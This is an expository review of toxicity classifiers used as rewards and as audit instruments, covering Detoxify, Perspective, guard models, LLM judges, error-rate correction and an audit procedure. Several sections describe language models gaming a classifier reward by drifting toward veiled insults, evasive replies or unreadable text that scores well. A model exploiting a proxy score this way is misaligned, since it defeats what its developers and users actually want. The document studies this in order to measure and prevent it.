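Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a language model on scores from Detoxify's RoBERTa classifier, probably the unbiased model. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had no safety training, because the finished version hardly ever gave toxic replies. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, the reply with the lowest toxicity score was labelled preferred and the one with the highest was labelled rejected. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward, with a β of 0.1.

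On 100 new prompts, the share of replies that scored 0.5 or more fell from 23% to 11%. The same classifier chose the training pairs and graded the outcome, no person rated the replies, and Wehner and Fritz ran the experiment only once. The result shows that the model learned to produce replies with lower scores, but not how much less hostile it became.

Building the pairs this way could also teach the model to avoid harmless text. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a reply that scores 0.02 counts as better than one that scores 0.03. If 23% of the sampled replies were toxic, as in the test, all five replies would have been below the threshold for at least a quarter of the prompts (0.77⁵ is 27%). Pairs from those prompts teach the model whatever makes the classifier score one harmless reply higher than another, which may be only a group name.

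Other experiments grade the trained model with a second classifier. *A Snapshot of Influence* trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to continue short prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, then tested it on 400 longer toxic texts, using a different hate speech classifier to score the results. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses the same two classifiers and applies the second one to 500 held-out prompts at every training step. It explains that the second classifier is independent of the reward, so training does not optimise its score.

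The second classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, may have been built for Danish, since "da" is the usual code for that language. If so, it is poorly suited to scoring English text, however independent it may be. Both papers took this set-up from a published Hugging Face example, so the same choice may appear in other work.

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper check with human raters. The researchers steered language models by shifting the output of selected attention heads. They derived the direction of each shift from pairs of toxic and non-toxic paraphrases, and used Detoxify only to grade the results. With Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, Detoxify's average score fell by 23% to 28% on three collections of text. Two people then rated a sample of 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. Their average toxicity rating fell by 23%, from 0.240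 to 0.184.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement is real, but the human evidence for it is weak. If each of the two averages covers 120 ratings, the drop is about seven ratings, which could easily be due to chance. The printed averages also don't correspond to whole numbers of yes-or-no ratings.

Their tests of stronger steering are more informative. When they doubled the strength on 72 heads, Detoxify's score fell from 0.32 to 0.01, close to perfect. But perplexity doubled, and a language model judge's fluency rating fell from 1.28 to 0.45 on a three-point scale. Detoxify gave its best score to the least readable text, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen that setting.

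### Rewarding toxicity on purpose

Some researchers reward toxicity instead of penalising it, either to build test cases for safety systems or to make research models that misbehave deliberately. Since a swear word or a slur is often enough for a high score, the model can learn to produce offensive words without the behaviour that the researchers wanted to study. If a safety filter blocks a thousand such texts, this shows only that it recognises swearing. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which generates toxic data in this way, notes that narrow rewards often lead language models to produce incoherent text. A classifier that takes more account of context should be less likely to give high scores for offensive words alone, but someone still has to read a sample of the texts to check that they are what the researchers intended.

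### Testing the remedies

The three-reply example can be used to test several proposed remedies. The table gives each reply's final probability, with β at 0.2 unless stated otherwise. All the figures are invented or calculated from invented scores.

| Training set-up | Accurate answer | Veiled insult | Evasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Reward = 1 − toxicity | 1.5% | 34% | 65% |
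| Stronger penalty, β = 1 | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| Average with a second classifier that scores the replies 0.30, 0.60 and 0.05 | 8% | 12% | 80% |
| Added reward for usefulness of 1, 0.5 and 0 | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| Classifier corrected to score the quotation 0.10 | 46% | 18% | 35% |

A stronger divergence penalty limits the damage, but at any value of β the veiled insult still becomes more likely relative to the accurate answer, because the classifier scores it lower. The penalty also preserves any genuine abuse in the starting model, since it limits good and bad changes alike. Lowering β to 0.05 brings the veiled insult back down to 20%, but only because the evasive reply, which scores slightly lower, rises to 80%.

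The penalty also has to measure divergence from the right model. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of PPO, the most common reinforcement learning method in these experiments, that penalises divergence from the previous training round's model. This keeps the change in each round small, but many small changes can still take the model far from where it started.

Averaging several classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. In the table, the second classifier detects the veiled insult, so the insult's share falls to 12%. Taking the higher of the two scores for each reply would cut that share further, to 4%, but would raise the evasive reply's share to 94%. If the second classifier also missed the insult, the insult would be as common as before. Detoxify's three models and Perspective all use Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so combining them is a weak safeguard.

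Wehner and Fritz tested a related idea with probes, which are simple classifiers that work from a language model's internal numbers instead of its text. Training against ten probes left 15% of replies toxic, compared with 14% for training against one. Newly trained probes could still recognise toxic replies well after either kind of training, with AUCs of 99.2% and 92.6%, compared with 77.0% after training on Detoxify's judgements. They conclude that retraining a probe afterwards is usually enough and that ensembles add little. However, all the probes learned from labels supplied by the same Detoxify model, so the experiment did not test probes with independent labels.

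A second reward for another quality can discourage evasion. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences and rewards it both for a low toxicity score and for keeping the original meaning. In the table, a reward for usefulness cuts the evasive reply from 65% to 9%, but the veiled insult rises to 58% because it answers part of the question and the toxicity classifier still misses it. The training method in *Text Detoxification* also divides the rewards for each sentence by their standard deviation. Three rewrites with rewards of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 therefore get the same training signal as three with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the classifier's smallest errors count as much as the clearest differences in its scores.

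Adding contrast tests to the classifier's training data addresses the errors in the classifier itself. If the classifier learned to give the quotation a score of 0.10, the accurate answer would keep most of its probability (46%). The veiled insult would stay near its starting level, because training on quotations does not teach the classifier to recognise hostility in polite words. This fits Luz de Araujo and Roth's results, in which training on HateCheck cases did not help with whole classes of test left out of the training. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model against a classifier corrected this way, so the benefit for the final model remains a prediction.

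A held-out evaluator can reveal that training has gone wrong, though it does not improve the training itself. To be useful, it should be trained on different texts and labels than the reward classifier, and it must be accurate on the kind of text being judged. It also has to be kept out of development, because a developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the evaluator has started to optimise for that evaluator too.

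Another check is to infer from a trained model's behaviour what it was rewarded for. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained small models with a toxicity classifier's score as a penalty, then estimated the reward from the models' outputs alone. The estimates classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The researchers suggest that a reward estimated this way could expose a reliance on misleading features of the text. However, agreement with the original classifier is not enough to expose that reliance, because an estimate that copied the classifier perfectly would also copy its mistakes.

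The most direct check is to have people read replies chosen at random. In the example, a person who read 100 random replies from before training and 100 from after it would expect to find about 20 veiled insults in the first set and 34 in the second. A person who read only the replies the classifier flagged would find one or two accurate answers and no insults.

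## How far the scores can be trusted in an audit

Auditors often use a toxicity classifier to compare two systems, such as two chatbots or two versions of the same one. The comparison works only if the classifier makes errors at about the same rates on both. But those errors depend on style, and two systems rarely write in the same style, so the less toxic system can receive the higher measured toxicity rate.

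Suppose System A swears casually and 1% of its replies are truly toxic. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic replies, because they contain swear words, but it also flags 6% of the harmless ones. System B is polite, and 3% of its replies are toxic, mostly through veiled contempt. The classifier catches only 40% of these and flags 1% of B's harmless replies. The table gives the results for 10,000 replies from each system.

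| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 100 | 300 |
| Toxic replies flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 594 | 97 |
| All flagged replies | 674 | 217 |
| Measured toxicity rate | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| True toxicity rate | 1% | 3% |

System A looks three times as toxic as system B, but the true ratio is the reverse. Scoring more replies, even a million from each system, would shrink the margins of error but leave the measured rates at 6.7% and 2.2%.

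### Correcting the measured rate

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards to the true rate. The detection rate is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate. The flagged texts are the detected toxic ones plus the false positives:

measured rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving this for the true rate gives

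true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For System A, this is (6.74% − 6%) / (80% − 6%) = 0.74 / 74, or 1%. For System B, it is (2.17% − 1%) / (40% − 1%) = 1.17 / 39, or 3%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 0.74 for System A and 0.39 for System B. When J is close to zero, the classifier flags toxic and harmless texts at almost the same rate, and dividing by such a small number makes the correction useless.

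### Why each system needs its own error rates

Estimating the error rates once for both systems saves work but can give impossible results. In the example, the average detection rate is 60% and the average false positive rate is 3.5%. The formula then gives 5.7% for System A and an impossible −2.4% for System B.

Correcting both measured rates with the same error rates cannot reverse a wrong ranking. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the false positive rate and leaves the measured difference divided by J. J is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect classifier, so the correction enlarges the difference without changing its direction. Here, a gap of 4.6 percentage points in the wrong direction becomes 8.1 points.

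Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in a real comparison that measured correctness instead of toxicity. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions with known answers, and a third language model, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was right. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
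|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judgements | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval did not show that anything was wrong. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++, a newer method, starts from the rate in a hand-labelled sample of a model's own answers and adjusts it if the judge's average verdict on the sample differs from its average on all the answers. It got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size.

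Checking that the two J values are similar does not make it safe to share a correction. On mathematics questions, the difference between the J values was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid when the hand-labelled texts differ from the audited ones, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a text is truly correct. For a toxicity classifier, this means every harmless text must have the same chance of being flagged as toxic. Swear words, group names and dialect all change that chance, so error rates measured on HateCheck or on another chatbot's replies are a poor substitute for rates measured on the audited system.

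### How much an auditor has to read

When toxic text is rare, a small change in the estimated false positive rate can greatly change the corrected toxicity rate. If an auditor estimates System A's false positive rate at 5% instead of 6%, the corrected toxicity rate is 2.3% instead of 1%.

The margin of error that Lee and colleagues derive comes from uncertainty in the measured rate, the false positive rate and the detection rate. In the variance, the last two have weights of (1 − true rate)² and (true rate)². For System A, these are 0.98 and 0.0001, so nearly all the labelling effort should go into harmless texts, which are used to estimate the false positive rate. Even then, the auditor would need about 15,500 separately collected harmless texts to estimate A's toxicity rate to within half a percentage point. The auditor could get the same precision by reading 1,500 random replies from A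 and counting the toxic ones.

An auditor can work more efficiently by labeling some of the audited replies themselves, sampling the flagged and unflagged ones separately. For System B, suppose the auditor reads all 217 flagged replies and finds 120 toxic ones, then reads 1,000 of the 9,783 unflagged replies and finds 18. Each unflagged reply in the sample represents 9.783 replies, so the auditor estimates that 176 of the unflagged replies are toxic. The estimated total is 296 in 10,000, or 3.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. For System A, reading 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged replies would give an estimate of 1%, with a margin of roughly 0.4 points. After reading about 2,500 replies in all, the auditor can say that B is more toxic.

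Random samples of the same sizes, drawn without the classifier, would have margins of about 0.5 and 1.0 points. In this example, the classifier saves some reading but is far from replacing it.

The auditor needs to weight B's labelled replies because the sample contains every flagged reply but only about a tenth of the others. Pooling the replies without weights gives a detection rate of 120 out of 138, or 87%, and a false positive rate of 97 out of 1,079, or 9%. The real figures are 40% and 1%. The formula gives a toxicity rate of about −9% with the pooled figures and 3.0% again with the weighted ones.

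### Perspective's changes and closure

Even a comparison of similar systems can go wrong if the classifier changes between measurements. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023 and compared the results with the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% drop, although the counts give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

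Researchers rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public Stanford leaderboard that was then only about six months old. HELM's maintainers had scored each model when they added it, so the original scores did not all come from the same version of Perspective. After rescoring, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its share stayed at 9.6%.

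Many of these models scored so close together that a small shift could reorder them. Rescoring everything at once makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't show that the newer version is more accurate. The new ranking could still be wrong if the models differ in style.

Old and new scores can also mix within a single result. Researchers usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. If they rescore a model's continuations but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the newer version of Perspective scores as non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than when the prompts are rescored too.

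Hartmann and colleagues treat this silent retraining as one of Perspective's main faults. Jigsaw published no list of changes and said that its announcements might not cover every update. Hartmann's review includes 223 papers that used Perspective rather than criticising it, and 61 of these used it to evaluate language models. Researchers were still doing so in January 2026, when *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* compared seven models by their Perspective scores.

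No one will be able to repeat such comparisons after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service for the Perspective API. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to another tool, and it attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a replacement classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available. The archive also can't be used to score a new chatbot's output, and Hartmann and colleagues advise using it only for historical comparison.

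### Circular evaluation

Hartmann and colleagues also describe circular use of Perspective. Researchers labelled training data with its scores, tested the resulting classifiers and language models against its scores or benchmarks built from them, and took good results as evidence of low toxicity.

A classifier that copied Perspective exactly would get a perfect score on a test labelled with Perspective, even on the quotations and reclaimed slurs that Perspective gets wrong. A more accurate classifier would score lower on those texts. The same problem arises when Perspective is used to evaluate a language model whose developers filtered its training data with Perspective. If the model has lost some of its ability to write in African-American English, its toxicity score will not show the loss and may even be lower because of it.

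Switching to Detoxify only partly removes the circularity, because Detoxify shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues have not measured how much the circularity distorts published results, and they note that their case rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search. They add that Perspective's faults are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their tools. A closed service with fewer known faults may just have had fewer outside tests.

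### Guard models and moderation services

The obvious replacements are OpenAI's moderation service, which returns scores for a fixed list of harms, and guard models. A guard model is a language model further trained to check text against a safety policy. Two examples, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are free to download.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both gives repeatable results and states clearly what it measures. They base this on documentation and earlier studies, and did not test the tools themselves. They criticise Detoxify for inheriting Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, covering seven languages where Perspective covered eighteen, and giving high scores to profanity whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's service has thirteen fixed categories, and its usual name, omni-moderation-latest, can refer to a different model from one month to the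 next. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a written prompt, which users can adapt, but the result then depends on who wrote the prompt, and users rarely keep track of prompt versions.

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran HateCheck on three systems in April and May 2025, with a score threshold of 0.5. The percentages below come from their counts.

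| System | Categories that count as a flag | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | hate only | 2.0% | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation | any harm | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | hate only | 2.7% | 19.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | any harm | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Perspective | identity attack only | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| Perspective | any harm | 44.7% | 8.5% |

OpenAI's hate categories caught every hateful case, including the misspelt and implicit ones, and wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless cases. Even if all 23 were among the 173 denouncements that quote hate, the service classified at least 150 of those denouncements correctly, or 87%. Perspective classified 15.6% of them correctly in 2020. By the same reasoning, Llama Guard 3 classified at least 82% correctly. Counting every category raises OpenAI's false positive rate to 35.5%, but some of these flags are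 probably correct under another definition, since HateCheck includes abuse that targets no protected group.

With the same attribute and threshold, Perspective later made fewer than half as many false positives as in December 2020 but missed nearly twice as much hate.

OpenAI's near-perfect result warrants caution for two reasons. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so developers could have trained on it. Willats and colleagues also work for Contextual AI, which offers a competing product, although OpenAI's hate categories slightly outscored that product here. To test new cases, they put Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people into HateCheck's templates. F1 fell from 0.996 to 0.923 for OpenAI's hate categories, from 0.887 to 0.420 for Llama Guard's, and from 0.851 to 0.143 for Perspective's identity attack. The systems may have learned HateCheck's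 seven groups instead of a general idea of hate. But many policies do not protect the new groups, so a system that applied such a policy correctly would also miss these cases.

Guard models do much worse on real posts with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general language models on the 300 posts that community members had labelled for *IYKYK*. Agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10, which is worse than chance, to 0.30. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two set-ups did better, both from OpenAI with definitions in the prompt.

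Llama Guard 3 often flagged the n-word and the f-word even in reclaimed uses. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. WildGuard checks requests to chatbots, so the test was unfair to it, but an auditor who ran it on social media posts would get the same result.

Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy prompt stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 on reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it gave of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from flagging less overall, and Chance and Chang warn that the change could let more real abuse through.

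### Language models as judges

An auditor can also ask a general language model to grade each text. Unlike Detoxify, such a judge can follow a definition of toxicity that excludes friendly swearing and quotation. In a study by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer than half as many expert replies to hate speech as Perspective's toxicity score did. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) measured how closely the scores of six judges and a fine-tuned toxicity classifier followed human ratings in nine languages. The classifier beat all six judges only in Chinese, and its scores followed the human ratings poorly in the other eight languages.

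Some researchers already use language models instead of toxicity classifiers. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used one to rate toxicity from 1 to 5. The researchers rejected Perspective and Detoxify because their scores express how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. They compared two language models with human ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano did better, but they chose Google's small Gemma 3 model because GPT-4.1-nano cost nearly ten times as much.

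However, judges react to surface features too. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which of two answers was safer. Adding apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and combining several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the example at the start of this section, such a judge could favour the polite System B for the same reason that a toxicity classifier does.

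A judge can also inherit Jigsaw's definition through its prompt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) prints a classification prompt for Jigsaw's comments that lists "profanity or sexual vulgarity" as toxic, so a model that follows it will flag friendly swearing. The paper's judge prompt also includes another classifier's verdict as supplementary information that may be wrong. The judge can then copy that classifier's mistakes, so an auditor who wants an independent second opinion should leave the verdict out.

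### Human raters

The correction formula depends on human labels. People recognise quotations and veiled insults more reliably than most classifiers can, but their judgements are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. With toxicity, that rule can affect the result as much as the systems do. If one panel objects to casual swearing and another does not, they can find different "true" rates for System A and may even rank the systems differently. A corrected rate therefore estimates how much of the text one panel would label toxic under one set of instructions.

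Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity for any successor to Perspective. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and Pozzobon and colleagues cite evidence that reading highly toxic text can cause lasting psychological harm. Auditors can't ask people to read millions of replies, so they need a classifier to help choose which ones people read.

### The case for a small fixed classifier

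Detoxify is worse than a good language model at taking context into account, but it can score millions of replies cheaply, and an auditor can save the exact weights and run them again years later. The HELM maintainers compared models scored by different versions of a classifier, which fixed weights would have prevented. Anyone can also test Detoxify for the faults described in the earlier sections without depending on a company to keep a service open.

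A classifier can also help monitor one system over time. If its error rates stay the same, a change in the measured rate equals J times the change in the true rate. When System A's true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, its measured rate rises from 6.7% to 7.5%. Both measured rates are far too high, but the increase reflects a real one, so it is a good reason to start reading replies.

A classifier's error rates on a system's replies can change when the system's style changes. Suppose the developer trains System A to stop swearing, and the false positive rate falls from 6% to 1%. If the detection rate stays at 80%, the measured toxicity rate falls from 6.7% to 1.8%, even though 1% of the replies are still toxic. Training often changes style, so a before-and-after comparison needs new error rates for the retrained system.

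Fixed weights also become outdated as slurs and coded insults change. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining for this reason and object only that the retraining was unannounced. An auditor who wants fixed weights can also save a copy of a larger model, such as Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that an earlier Llama Guard is vulnerable to word substitutions too, so a larger model is not a complete remedy. Detoxify's main remaining advantages are low cost and speed, which make it a reasonable choice for selecting texts to read but a poor one for ranking systems without anyone reading the texts.

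### A procedure for an audit

An auditor who wants to compare two systems can take the following steps.

1. Name the construct. Write down what counts as toxic, including whether friendly swearing and quoted slurs do. "Jigsaw's definition" is not precise enough. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published definition requires a comment to be rude and also likely to make people leave, while the annotators' instructions accepted either. Whether toxic comments drive people away is itself disputed, and a 2025 experiment that they cite found that people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

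2. Fix the model version and the threshold before looking at the results. Record the weights, the labels that count, the way the software splits long texts, and the date. A hosted service can change without notice, so keep a control set of a few hundred texts and rescore it every time you add a system. If its scores change, rescore all the systems, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for leaderboards.

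3. Run contrast tests on the kind of text you are auditing. Take 50 harmless replies from each system, then add or remove a swear word, a group name or a quotation and score them again. If one system often writes text with a feature that moves the score, expect the two systems to have different error rates.

4. Label a sample of flagged and unflagged replies by hand, separately for each system. Use the same raters for both, and hide from them which system wrote a reply and whether the classifier flagged it. Have at least two people label each reply, and report how often they disagree.

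5. Correct each system's measured rate with its own weighted error rates. Fiedler recommends publishing the error rates, J for each system and the difference between the two J values, all with margins of error. If J is close to zero, or the margin of error for the difference between the corrected rates includes zero, report that the audit can't tell which system is more toxic.

6. Report a second instrument that learned from different labels, such as a guard model with your definition in its prompt. If the two instruments rank the systems differently, readers will know that the uncorrected ranking depends on the choice of tool. The second instrument can also search the replies that the first did not flag. For System B, these include 180 toxic replies, and reading the ones that the guard model flags is the quickest way to find out what the first classifier misses.
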